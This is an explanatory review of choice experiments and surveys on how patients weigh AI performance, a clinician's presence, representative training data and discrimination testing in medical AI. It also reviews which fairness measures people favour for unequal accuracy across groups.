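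Respondents chose between two versions of the visit, explained their choice in a sentence or less, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. Each person did this for six pairs of visits, making 36,000 visits across all respondents. Every visit used AI and cost the same, but six other features varied at random.

| Feature | Version | Change in probability of being chosen | Share of such visits chosen |
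|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance | Worse than a general practitioner | baseline | 31% |
| | About the same as a general practitioner | +19.1 points | 50% |
| | About the same as a specialist | +24.8 points | 56% |
| | Better than a specialist | +32.5 points | 63% |
| Clinician present | No | baseline | 41% |
| | Yes | +18.4 points | 59% |
| Training data | No information received | baseline | 46% |
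| | Disproportionately white, male and wealthy | no significant change | 46% |
| | Representative of the US population | +11.9 points | 58% |
| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No | baseline | 44% |
| | Yes | +11.1 points | 56% |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | No | baseline | 44% |
| | Yes | +11.1 points | 56% |
| Certified by the local hospital | No | baseline | 46% |
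| | Yes | +7.8 points | 54% |

The changes are the AMCEs that Bracic and colleagues published. The shares in the last column are calculated from them, assuming that each version of a feature appeared equally often and that skewed data had no effect.

Respondents picked about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without one, a difference of 18.4 points (the average marginal component effect, or AMCE). The paper describes this as being "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician, but relative to 41%, the increase is about 45%. The 18.4 points are also an average over every version of the other five features, which could hide a much larger effect when the AI is worse than a general practitioner than when it is better than a specialist.

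An AMCE of 11.9 points also does not mean that 11.9% of people care about representative data. Suppose a respondent picks the visit with representative data whenever only one visit in a pair has it, and otherwise picks at random. She would pick about 83% of the visits with representative data, rather than all of them, because sometimes both visits have it. She would also pick about 33% of the visits with no information about the data, because sometimes neither visit has representative data. The difference is 50 points. If about a quarter of respondents chose this way and the rest ignored whether the data were representative, the average would be about 12 points. A mild preference shared by everyone could produce the same average.

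Performance had the largest effect, which Bracic called surprising in comments accompanying Wighton's *Medical AI* (2026). But the size of an effect depends on which versions of a feature the researchers offer, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, their review of 27 studies that used choice experiments on health AI. In the rash experiment, 19.1 of the 32.5 points came from the AI being as good as a general practitioner rather than worse. A hospital would have little reason to offer a tool that is worse. Among tools at least as good as a general practitioner, the best performance added only 13.4 points, which is less than a clinician's presence added and not much more than representative data did. Representative data also added more than an improvement from general practitioner to specialist level, which was worth 5.7 points.

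Bracic says in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* that the advantage of this method is that it shows what patients choose, not only what they call important in the abstract. The reasons respondents gave were similar to what their choices showed. When explaining their first choice, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance, 22.7% the clinician and about 13.5% the quality of the data.

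The choices were hypothetical. Respondents also had to pick one of two AI visits, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would refuse AI trained on skewed data.

### Why did skewed data make no difference?

Respondents neither favored nor disfavored AI trained on a disproportionately white, male and wealthy dataset, compared with AI whose training data was not described. The true effect may not be zero. The researchers set a very strict threshold for statistical significance because they made many comparisons, and judging by the precision of their other estimates, a penalty of about two percentage points could have fallen short of it. Any average penalty was therefore much smaller than the 11.9-point gain from representative data.

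People chose an AI with skewed data no less often than one with no information about its data. This doesn't show that they would accept an accuracy gap, because the descriptions gave the AI's performance relative to doctors but never said that it was less accurate for any group. People also preferred representative data to skewed data by about 12 points, so the result doesn't show that they are indifferent to skewed data. Bracic and colleagues don't explain in their discussion why skewed data did no worse than no information, though they say they included the skewed dataset because it resembles many that developers now use.

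Respondents may have assumed that undisclosed data were skewed anyway. The survey could have encouraged this, because the words "No information received" drew attention to what was missing, often beside a visit with representative data. After a few pairs, most respondents would also have seen the skewed dataset and known it was possible. If this explanation is right, people asked to guess the mix of patients in undisclosed data should describe something close to the skewed dataset. Skewed data should also have done worse against undisclosed data in the first pair, when respondents had less reason to be suspicious, than in later pairs. Skewed data should also do worse in an experiment whose comparison group, like most patients in a clinic, reads nothing about the data.

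Few respondents brought up biased data in Pew's 2022 survey, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that the public is suspicious of it. But people who don't think of biased data on their own may still suspect it when a survey mentions data quality.

Another explanation is that many people don't see how the mix of patients in the data affects accuracy. The description named three characteristics of the dataset but didn't explain their consequences. It's not obvious, for example, why the wealth of the patients in the dataset would matter for a rash. If people didn't make the connection, they should guess the same accuracy for Black patients whether the data were skewed or undisclosed, and adding a sentence that explains the consequence should make them avoid the skewed dataset. However, this doesn't explain why respondents preferred representative data. Perhaps they took "representative"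 as a general mark of quality, like FDA approval, without thinking about particular groups.

Respondents may also have relied on the performance stated beside the data. A Black woman who reads that the AI is better than a specialist could reasonably assume that this is true for her, whatever data the developers used. If respondents reasoned this way, skewed data should put people off once the performance statement is removed, and should matter more beside "about the same as a general practitioner" than beside "better than a specialist". The 36,000 answers could be used to check the second prediction, but the paper reports only averages. This explanation also has difficulty accounting for the 11.9 points that representative data added when respondents saw the same performance statement. If that statement made the data irrelevant, representative data should have made no difference either.

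Only one of the three explanations, that people assume undisclosed data are poor, accounts for both results on its own. That makes it the most plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and all three could be partly true.

An average effect near zero could also hide opposite reactions. White men might expect skewed data to suit them, while women and Black respondents expect the reverse. The comparison by gender doesn't support this, because women and men did not differ significantly in how they responded to the data. The article doesn't make the same comparison by race, and the average would barely reflect a change among Black respondents. They were 12.7% of the sample, so even if skewed data had made them 10 points less likely to choose a visit, the overall average would have fallen by only about 1.3 points, which the experiment could have missed.

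### Two other choice experiments

An Australian experiment is evidence that people can care about unrepresentative data even when they know how well the AI performs. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 people eligible for breast screening to choose between programs that used AI. The AI represented all women, 75% of women or about half of women, and its accuracy ranged from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them.

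Participants preferred AI that represented more women. Based on the researchers' model, about 56% of participants would choose a program representing all women over an otherwise identical one representing half of women. Representing half instead of all lowered a program's appeal about as much as a 10-percentage-point drop in the share of radiologists it outperformed.

So people don't always ignore information about the data when they are told how accurate a tool is. But the phrase "represents about half of women" may have had an effect because it is a much plainer warning than a list of who is overrepresented in a dataset. Any woman who reads it can see that she has an even chance of being left out. The Australian experiment also had no version that withheld information about the data, so we can't tell from it whether people assume the worst when told nothing.

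The preference varied in strength among participants. Pearce and colleagues sorted them into three groups by their pattern of choices. The largest group (42%) disliked AI replacing radiologists and gave little weight to whom it represented. Another 40% cared most about accuracy and somewhat about representation. The remaining 18% appeared to care a great deal about representation, but this group's estimates are hard to believe because they also imply a preference for less accurate AI.

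Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, found more support for the idea that people rely on overall performance. They showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Among other things, the labels showed whether the developers had validated the app externally, on patients from elsewhere, or only internally. External validation is a better guide to whether a tool will work for new kinds of patients.

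| Information on the label | Change in probability that patients would trust the app more | Change in probability that patients would be more likely to use it |
|---|---|---|
| High rather than low performance | +16.6 points | +14.9 points |
| The patient's health care provider verifies the results | +15.5 points | +17.9 points |
| External rather than internal validation | +2.8 points | +3.6 points |

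Patients gave much more weight to how accurate the app was than to whether it would be as accurate for other people. They may have thought the performance figures made further evidence unnecessary, or they may not have known why external validation matters. Nearly four in five had at least a bachelor's degree, so the general public would probably find the difference between accuracy and external validation at least as hard to understand.

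### An earlier experiment with a promise of unbiased AI

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite approach, promising people that AI was unbiased. The vignette experiment took place in January and February 2021, before most people had used an AI chatbot. The researchers deliberately recruited large numbers of people from minority groups. The 2,675 US respondents included 575 Black, 550 Hispanic, 550 Asian, 350 Native American and 650 White adults.

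Respondents imagined having symptoms of either leukemia or sleep apnea. Their primary care doctor offered them a choice between seeing a specialist for the diagnosis and going to a clinic where AI would do the whole analysis. Their insurance would cover only one, and either would cost them the same. Unlike respondents in the rash experiment, they could choose a human over AI. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% chose the AI clinic.

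The researchers varied eight details of the story, each with two versions. One was the disease. The other seven were:

- whether the doctor said that scientific studies had proven the AI more accurate than even specialist physicians;
- whether a trained counselor at the AI clinic would interview the patient for 45 minutes;
- whether the AI would tailor its advice to the patient, using 36 measurements and attributes;
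- whether the AI was free of racial bias;
- whether the AI was free of financial bias;
- whether the primary care doctor would explain the results and take them into account, or leave the patient to read them online;
- whether the doctor encouraged the patient to use the AI clinic, by saying that he had been recommending it to all his patients and that the nurse had confirmed available appointments.

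Respondents who got the promise about racial bias first read that, according to research, racial and ethnic stereotypes can bias human physicians. They then read that the AI was "carefully designed and tested to ensure that treatment recommendations are unbiased". The other respondents read nothing about racial bias.

Robertson and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means the detail had no effect, and a ratio above 1 means it made people more likely to choose the AI clinic. For someone who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, a ratio of 1.48 means the chance of choosing AI rises from 50% to about 60%. Asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

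| Detail in the story | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI free of racial bias | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| AI free of financial bias | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.86* |
| AI proven more accurate | 1.48* | 1.76* | 1.42 | 1.68* | 1.69* | 0.82 |
| Doctor encourages use of AI | 1.25* | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.57* | 1.63* | 1.15 |
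| Counselor listens to the patient | 1.27* | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.48 |

The promise of no racial bias would raise a 50% chance of choosing AI to only about 52%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 57%, so the promise might have worked as well as the doctor's encouragement, which would raise a 50% chance to about 56%. In slides presenting the study, *Diverse Patient Attitudes Towards AI in Healthcare*, the researchers answer "maybe" to whether reassurances about bias help. They also quote a respondent who found AI less personal but liked the thought of an unbiased diagnosis.

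The promise may have had little effect because many people already thought AI was less biased than humans, as most respondents did in the survey that Rojahn and colleagues ran in March 2021. An accuracy gap would be news to such people, so a weak response to the promise doesn't imply a weak response to learning of a gap. Other respondents may have doubted the promise because it came with no figures.

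The primary care doctor's promise to explain the results and take them into account made no significant difference to patients' choices. This surprised the researchers, who had expected patients to be more willing to use AI if their own doctor made the final decision. But the doctor made the same promise about results from either clinic, so it gave patients no particular reason to choose AI. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the strong preference for a clinician in the rash experiment, where respondents often had to choose between a visit with a clinician and one without.

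### How each racial and ethnic group chose

Black respondents were less likely than White respondents to choose the AI clinic, and Native American respondents were more likely to. If a White respondent had a 50% chance of choosing AI, a comparable Black respondent would have about a 42% chance and a comparable Native American respondent about 58%. Hispanic and Asian respondents did not differ significantly from White respondents.

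These figures adjust for people's trust in AI companies, hospitals and their own providers, and for age, income, education and other characteristics. Without the adjustment for trust, both differences were smaller and neither was statistically significant. In this sample, 57% of Black respondents trusted AI companies, compared with 49% of White and 44% of Native American respondents. So Black respondents chose AI less often than White respondents with the same level of trust, but the evidence that they chose it less often overall is weak. Robertson and colleagues suggest that structural racism may have left Black patients with a lasting distrust of medicine. They call the Native American result a puzzle, and note that their Native American respondents were older and more conservative than Native Americans nationally.

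The promise of no racial bias had its largest estimated effect among Hispanic respondents, but that effect was not statistically significant, and chance could easily produce differences of this size between the groups. If Black respondents had a 50% chance of choosing AI without the promise, their chance with it could be anywhere from about 44% to 63%. This range is too wide to show whether Black patients care about such a promise, even though the experiment included far more Black respondents than an ordinary national sample of the same size would.

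The promise of no financial bias had a significant effect only among Native American respondents. Testing eight details in five groups made 40 comparisons, and about two of them would look significant by chance even if no detail had any effect, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Proof of better accuracy made White, Hispanic and Asian respondents more likely to choose AI. The estimate for Black respondents was also positive but not quite statistically significant, and there was no sign that the proof persuaded Native American respondents. The doctor in the story said that the AI was more accurate than specialists, but not whether this was true for patients of every race. Some respondents may have doubted that it was true for people like them. The researchers could not test this because no version of the story gave the AI's accuracy for each group.

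## How much does fairness count against performance, explanation and a doctor's responsibility?

In conjoint experiments in Denmark and Singapore, people chose between medical AI systems that differed in several ways, including how well they performed and whether anyone had tested them for discrimination. In both countries, testing for discrimination affected people's choices more than performance did. But every system was at least as good as a doctor, so the results don't show that people would accept worse care for the sake of fairness.

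### How choices become percentages

The American experiment about a rash measured each feature's effect in percentage points. The Danish and Singaporean researchers instead reported relative importance, which divides 100% among all the features. They calculated it by fitting a statistical model to people's choices, which gives each version of each feature a score called a part-worth. The higher an option's total score, the more likely people are to choose it. The range between a feature's best and worst part-worths is the most that the feature can change the total score. A feature's relative importance is its range divided by the sum of all the features' ranges.

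Both teams used programs from Sawtooth Software, whose *Appendix A* illustrates the calculation with a product that varies in brand, color and price. For one respondent the ranges are 40 for brand, 20 for color and 90 for price, so price has a relative importance of 60% and brand about 27%. The prices in this example run from $50 to $100. If a narrower spread of prices had cut price's range from 90 to 45, its importance would have fallen to 43% and brand's would have risen to 38%, even though the respondent cared about brand as much as before. Researchers can therefore make a feature look more or less important by offering versions that differ more or less widely.

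### The results in Denmark and Singapore

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,027 adults from a panel sample designed to represent the Danish population. Respondents imagined that the health service was using AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. In each of twelve questions, they chose one of three AI systems or "None of these".

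Toh, Chan and colleagues adapted the survey for Singapore in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025). Between August and October 2023, 596 members of a health survey panel chose between AI systems that a hospital might use to help diagnose and treat them.

| Feature | Versions | Relative importance in Denmark | Relative importance in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
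| Who is responsible | The doctor; the AI system | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a doctor's decision; less explainable; no explanation | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Discrimination | Tested; not tested | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Performance | Much better than a doctor; somewhat better; as good | 6.6% | about 9% |
| Severity of illness | Minor only; minor and severe | 1.5% | about 11% |
| Type of decision | Diagnosis; treatment | 3.0% | about 5% |

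The Danish percentages seem to be calculated from each feature's highest part-worth rather than from the gap between its highest and lowest. Using the gap gives 48% for responsibility, 25% for explanation, 15% for testing and 7% for performance, so the order stays the same.

The part-worths also show more clearly how strong these preferences were. Someone with the average Danish part-worths would have about a 77% chance of choosing a system tested for discrimination over an otherwise identical untested one. She would have about a 64% chance of choosing a system much better than a doctor over one that was only as good, and about a 98% chance of choosing a system where a doctor was responsible for the decisions over one where the AI was.

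Some of the differences between the two countries may come from how the percentages were calculated. The Danish percentages are based on the average part-worths of the whole sample, while Toh and colleagues seem to have calculated percentages for each respondent and then averaged them. Suppose half of respondents want AI only for minor illnesses and the other half want it for severe ones too. Their part-worths cancel out in the average, so severity looks unimportant. Averaging each person's percentages would make severity look important, because it influenced every respondent. This could explain why severity counted for so much more in Singapore. Since the percentages must add up to 100, it could also explain part of the lower figure for responsibility there.

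Toh and colleagues say that Singaporeans preferred explainability to a doctor's responsibility, because "can be explained like a doctor's" had the highest part-worth (preference score) of any version. But part-worths can only be compared between versions of the same feature, because the model usually centers each feature's scores on zero. For example, if responsibility scored 1.5 and −1.5, and explanation scored 1.6, −0.5 and −1.1, explanation would have the highest single score, but responsibility would make more difference to people's choices (a range of 3.0 against 2.7). Relative importance, which is based on this range, is the better guide, and responsibility ranks first on it.

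They also found no significant differences between Singapore's ethnic groups, and conclude that the groups broadly share these priorities. But the survey could easily have missed a real difference, because 517 of the 596 respondents were Chinese and only 17 were Malay. The relative importance of testing among Malay respondents could plausibly be anywhere from 9.5% to 19.5%.

### What does "tested for discrimination" mean?

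Respondents learned whether someone had tested the system for discrimination, but not what the tests found. A skin cancer tool found to be 20 percentage points less accurate on dark skin would therefore count as "tested" and gain from it. Most respondents probably assumed that a tested system had passed, in which case the 15% or so measures how much they valued reassurance. The experiments didn't measure how they would react to a bad result.

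The introduction to the Danish survey may also have made testing seem more urgent, because respondents read there that AI systems sometimes make errors or "differentiate unjustly between patients". Ploug and colleagues defend the description as true and think the risk that it biased answers is low, though they can't rule it out.

### Every system was at least as good as a doctor

Ploug and colleagues assumed that hospitals would only introduce AI known to perform at least as well as a trained professional, so they included no systems that performed worse. They acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have changed how much performance counted. Toh and colleagues used the same three performance levels. The low percentages for performance therefore measure how much people cared about AI being better than a doctor. Someone who would refuse any system worse than a doctor could still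 give performance little weight in these experiments, because every system met that minimum.

Performance had the largest effect in the American experiment, largely because Bracic and colleagues included AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Its relative importance was 35% with that version included and would be roughly 18% without it, if people weighed the other features the same way.

The Danish results support the fairly narrow conclusion that once a system is as good as a doctor, many people would rather have it tested for discrimination than have it perform even better. Offered a tested system that was as good as a doctor and an untested one that was much better, someone with the average Danish part-worths would choose the tested one about 65% of the time. Toh and colleagues go further and conclude that there is an obligation to make AI explainable, subject to doctors' oversight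 and tested for discrimination before improving its quality, but that doesn't follow for a system that is still worse than a doctor.

A tool that is better than doctors on average can still be worse than them for one group, and these experiments did not test that situation. Researchers could test more directly what people would give up for equal accuracy by asking them to choose between a tool that finds 90% of cancers on light skin and 70% on dark skin and one that finds 80% on both.

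Studies disagree on whether people would give up accuracy for an explanation. Toh and colleagues cite an American study by Nussberger and colleagues, in which participants rated explanations as more important for high-stakes decisions such as medical care, but preferred accuracy when they had to choose. They also cite a survey by Busch and colleagues of more than 13,800 hospital patients in 43 countries, in which about 70% preferred explainable AI even if it was somewhat less accurate. The Health Foundation's British respondents split evenly between accuracy and explanation.

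Another way to compare features is to ask how much of one people would give up for another. Pearce and colleagues did this with waiting time in their Australian experiment on breast screening. Participants would wait about eight days longer for their results if the AI represented all women rather than about half. The article reports that they would wait an extra week for a 5% improvement in accuracy, but the wait calculated from the published model is just under four days for AI that outperformed another five in every 100 radiologists. Unlike relative importance, a waiting time doesn't automatically change when researchers widen the range of some other feature. But even the least accurate AI in this experiment was better than 75% of radiologists, so the experiment couldn't show how women would respond to an AI that was worse than most radiologists.

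### Asking people to choose between fairness and performance

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked people directly about the conflict in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. They surveyed 743 US adults selected to match the census, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 people who worked with AI. After excluding those who failed more than one attention check, they analyzed 516, 607 and 140 respondents, respectively.

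The researchers defined a fair system as one that "works equally well for everyone" regardless of race, gender, sexual orientation and ability, which is close to having no accuracy gap. Most respondents then read that treating everyone equally might make a system's predictions less accurate, while some read that better performance might come at the expense of equal treatment. They were then asked whether the developers should prioritize fairness or performance.

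The US public was almost evenly split between fairness and performance when the researchers combined the results for four kinds of AI system. Respondents leaned toward performance for movie recommendations and for a medical clinic's AI that predicted disease and automatically adjusted patients' treatment plans, but toward fairness for bank loans and marketing. The results for each system combine all three samples, so they don't show what share of the US public would put performance first in medicine.

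In the regression table, a positive coefficient means a preference for performance. The coefficient for the medical system is +0.378 compared with the bank's, which agrees with the written results. The negative coefficient for liberal respondents also agrees with the text, which says they were more likely than conservatives to prioritize fairness. The coefficient for crowdworkers is positive, though the text describes them as less likely to prioritize performance. One of the two must be wrong, but this doesn't affect the finding about medicine.

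The high stakes of medicine probably don't explain the preference for performance, because the coefficient for movie recommendations was almost as large (+0.342). Respondents may have thought of discrimination more readily when the subject was loans or advertising. Black respondents and people who had experienced discrimination were not significantly more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance.

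The question also left out which groups would lose accuracy and how much. Making a tool fairer might mean missing one more cancer per 1,000 patients in the group it serves best, or 50 more per 1,000 in every group. A respondent could sensibly choose fairness in the first case and performance in the second.

In another part of the survey, Jakesch and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of each value separately, and respondents generally rated them all as very or extremely important. Separate ratings can hide large differences in priorities. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, a study unrelated to AI, doctors rated seven considerations almost equally, each getting between 12% and 16% of the total. When relative importance was calculated from choices instead, safety for the fetus got 71%.

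### How often do researchers include fairness?

Most choice experiments on health AI leave fairness out. In their August 2026 review of 27 such studies, Zhang and colleagues found only seven that included a feature they classified as fairness. Of the 163 features they counted across the studies, 27 concerned how the AI presents information, although presentation was often the least important feature.

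Fairness was neither the most nor the least important feature in any of the seven studies. The AI's effectiveness came first in four of them, responsibility in two (Denmark and Singapore) and governance, such as regulatory approval, in one. Across all the studies, effectiveness came first in 17 of the 30 settings the reviewers compared.

Those rankings also depend on how widely each feature varied between the options people were shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese experiment in which accuracy varied from 60% to 100% but the time taken for a diagnosis varied only from 0 to 30 minutes, so accuracy could influence people's choices far more.

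"Fairness" also means different things in these studies. In the Danish and Singaporean studies, it means testing for discrimination. In Pearce and colleagues' experiment, it means the share of women the AI represents. In Zhu and colleagues' study of a heart-rhythm app, it seems to mean validation on patients from elsewhere. Participants in these four studies were never told that a tool was less accurate for one group, so the results can't be combined into a single estimate of how much people mind an accuracy gap.

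The reviewers also used a 26-item checklist to assess how completely the 27 studies described their methods. The average study reported 84% of the items, and four reported all of them. But only 14 studies adequately reported how they randomized the survey, and only 10 explained which effects their design could estimate. Missing information makes the results harder to check, though as Zhang and colleagues point out, it doesn't mean the researchers did the work badly. For the Singapore study, the review lists the number of choices each person made and the method used to design them as unavailable.

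## When do people judge unequal accuracy to be unfair?

People don't regard every accuracy gap as unfair. In the few studies on the subject, people's judgements depended partly on why a tool seemed to be less accurate for one group. The results conflict on which kind of equality people want. People may also consider a gap unfair without rejecting the tool.

### Equal treatment can lead to unequal errors

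Some gaps in accuracy arise even when a tool treats everyone alike, because more people are at high risk in one group than in another. Imagine a tool that sorts people into high and low risk of a disease and flags everyone at high risk. Group A has 500 high-risk people out of 1,000, and group B has 200 out of 1,000, perhaps because fewer people in B smoke. In both groups, 60% of high-risk people and 10% of low-risk people have the disease.

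The tool flags 500 people in group A, of whom 300 are ill, and wrongly rates another 50 ill people as low risk. In group B, it flags 200 people, of whom 120 are ill, and misses another 80 who are ill. Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness, each requiring a different figure to be the same in both groups.

| Fairness measure | What must be the same in both groups | Group A (invented figures) | Group B (invented figures) |
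|---|---|---|---|
| Equal calibration | Share of flagged people who are ill | 60% | 60% |
| Equal accuracy | Share of all people classified correctly | 75% | 84% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of healthy people flagged | 31% | 10% |
| Equal sensitivity | Share of ill people flagged | 86% | 60% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all people flagged | 50% | 20% |

The tool applies one rule to everyone, and a flag indicates the same chance of illness in both groups (equal calibration), but its error rates differ. It is less accurate for A because it raises more false alarms there, but it also finds a larger share of A's ill people, so it isn't obvious which group is worse off.

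Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. A group's error rates depend on everyone in it, including people far from the cut-off, so two groups' rates can differ even if the tool treats people at the cut-off (the margin) identically. Forcing the rates to match can do harm. To find 86% of the ill people in B, the tool would have to flag about 510 of B's low-risk people, roughly 460 of them healthy, while leaving people in A with the same risk unflagged. This would raise B's false positive rate from 10% to about 68%. Srivastava and colleagues note that earlier researchers had proved that a tool cannot in general satisfy all such measures at once.

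Other gaps in accuracy are unrelated to differences in risk. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, are less accurate on darker skin. *Fairness in AI for healthcare* uses them as an example of unfairness in medical technology, and calls an AI model unfair if it leads to "unjustifiable differences in outcomes" for a marginalised group. By that definition, we need to know something about the cause of a gap before we can call it unfair.

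### An experiment with three cancer detection systems

In March 2026, Tong and colleagues published an experiment on whether people consider the cause of unequal accuracy when judging its fairness. Participants imagined a hospital using AI to detect cancer in patients of two races, called Race A and Race B. To indicate how the groups differed, most questions gave the accuracy of one model trained only on Race A and another trained only on Race B. The researchers left out each race's cancer rate because they thought it would confuse people. For example, a model that always predicts "no cancer" is highly accurate where cancer is rare.

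In some questions the two models were equally accurate, in others one or the other was more accurate by ten percentage points, and in the rest their accuracy was not given. The amount of training data also varied. It was the same for both races, three or 20 times as large for Race A, or unknown. Every participant answered questions about all 28 combinations.

For each one, participants rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and the final systems were:

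- 88% accurate for both races;
- 83% accurate for both races;
- 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

| What participants knew about the separate models | Which final systems they rated fairer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The equal system with the higher accuracy, ahead of both others |
| They were equally accurate | Both equal systems, ahead of the unequal one |
| They were ten points apart | The unequal system, clearly ahead of the equal one with average accuracy and less clearly ahead of the equal one with the higher accuracy |

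Participants preferred equal accuracy unless they had been told that the groups differed to begin with. When the separate models were ten points apart, a final system with the same gap got the highest average rating.

The amount of data seemed to matter too. When the race with the less accurate model also had less data, the unequal system still had the highest average, but its lead could have been due to chance. When that race had more data, the lead was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants blamed the accuracy gap on poor data collection in the first case and on cancer being harder to detect in that group in the second. That is plausible, but the researchers don't report a direct test of whether the lead differed between the two cases, and finding it significant in only one doesn't show that it did.

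The participants were also far from typical of the public. The researchers recruited them between November 2023 and January 2024 through computer science mailing lists at their university, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science. Of the 380 people who started the survey, only 85 finished it and passed the checks for careful answers. They were 21 to 42 years old, and 52 of them rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. People like this know that a model can be less accurate when it has too little data. Many respondents in the American experiment about a rash may not have made that connection, so the amount of data might matter less to the general public.

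The study also called the groups "Race A" and "Race B", which left out the history of any real racial group. Participants might have been less willing to assume that the difference was natural if they had read that a system was worse for Black patients. Finally, each person rated every system, but the statistical tests treated the ratings as if they came from different people, so the significance levels are only approximate.

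### Which kind of equality do people want?

Srivastava and colleagues asked people which skin cancer algorithm a hospital should deploy, and also tested which fairness measure best matched people's sense of discrimination. For the second question, they showed 100 online workers up to 20 pairs of algorithms for predicting skin cancer risk. For each pair, participants saw the race and gender of ten imaginary patients, the algorithms' predictions and the correct answers, then said which algorithm was more discriminatory. The researchers had expected equal accuracy to fit the answers best, but it fit only 3% of participants. Demographic parity fit 73%, and no measure clearly fit the other 24%.

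Taken literally, most participants' choices meant that an algorithm should label the same share of each group as at risk (demographic parity), regardless of how common cancer was in each group. When cancer rates differ, that would mean unnecessary treatment for one group or missed disease in another. But participants may have compared the predictions because that was easier than checking each one against the correct answer. When the researchers calculated the measures and showed them to another 20 people, demographic parity fit the choices of only nine. The sample is small, but this suggests that the difficulty of the task explains some of the original result.

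Equal accuracy did much better in a survey about kidney transplants. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024), Telukunta, Rao and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether a surgeon will accept a deceased donor's kidney for a particular patient. In December 2023 they recruited 85 people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept the answers from 75. Participants saw ten donors, each with ten possible recipients. For every recipient they saw the model's prediction, the surgeon's actual decision and details such as age, race and gender. They then rated the model's fairness from 1 to 7, overall and between older and younger patients, women and men, and Black patients and everyone else.

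The researchers assumed that each participant's rating was a weighted mixture of six fairness measures, and used an algorithm to find the weights that best fit everyone's ratings. They never asked participants to compare the measures. The table leaves out the sixth measure, which had little weight.

| Fairness measure | Weight for age | Weight for gender | Weight for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
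| Equal false positive rates | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Demographic parity | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Equal calibration | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Equal sensitivity | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Equal accuracy ranked first in all three comparisons, but this is weak evidence that people prefer it. Few participants could have worked out six statistics from a table of ten patients, so the weights describe a mathematical model of their ratings better than they describe how participants reasoned. The AI model they rated was also about equally accurate across groups, and participants generally thought it was fair. Someone who rated it as fair for an unrelated reason, such as trust in surgeons, could therefore look like a supporter of equal accuracy.

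The low weight on equal sensitivity is even harder to interpret. Only one or two of the ten patients in each table received the kidney, so participants had almost no information about whether the model was equally good at identifying these patients in each group. The study also used an unusual definition of accuracy, which was agreement with the surgeon, whether or not the surgeon had made the best decision for the patient.

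In a follow-up, Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, studied a tool that US transplant surgeons have used since January 2023. It estimates how many months a patient would wait for another good kidney, and how likely the patient is to die before then. Because the tool predicts numbers instead of yes or no, the researchers adapted the fairness measures into three new ones:

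- independence, which requires the same spread of predictions in each group;
- separation, which requires the same spread of predictions among patients for whom surgeons made the same decision;
- sufficiency, which requires that the same prediction goes with the same chance of a transplant in each group, much like calibration.

For race, separation had a weight of 0.44, sufficiency 0.42 and independence 0.14, which the researchers describe as a strong preference for separation and sufficiency. For gender and age, all the weights were between 0.27 and 0.40, fairly close to a third each.

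The follow-up provides little independent support for the first survey. It also recruited 85 people on Prolific in December 2023, this time keeping 83, and the two papers report identical demographics, so the participants may have been largely the same people. They were younger and better educated than the US population, and only 3.4% were Hispanic, compared with 18% nationally. Despite the similar samples, calibration had almost no weight in the first survey, while sufficiency, a closely related criterion, had a weight of at least 0.34 in the second. The surveys covered different tools, but such a large change suggests that the weights depend heavily on the method.

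In the follow-up, the researchers also concluded that the public would see the tool as completely fair by race and gender but completely unfair by age. They based this on a mathematical model, not on an average of the ratings. The tool's predictions differed far more by age than by race or gender, but older patients are more likely to die while waiting. Predictions can differ between groups and still be equally accurate, so this finding is not about unequal accuracy.

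In a much larger survey, the most popular fairness measure varied by country. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) asked 4,000 people in China, France, Japan and the United States to choose between fairness measures for hiring and awards. Japanese and American respondents most often chose equal sensitivity, which in hiring means that qualified men and women have the same chance of being selected. Chinese respondents most often chose equal sensitivity combined with equal false positive rates. French respondents most often wanted the same number of people selected from each group. These results cover only the 1,533 people who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly, including 284 of the 1,000 American respondents.

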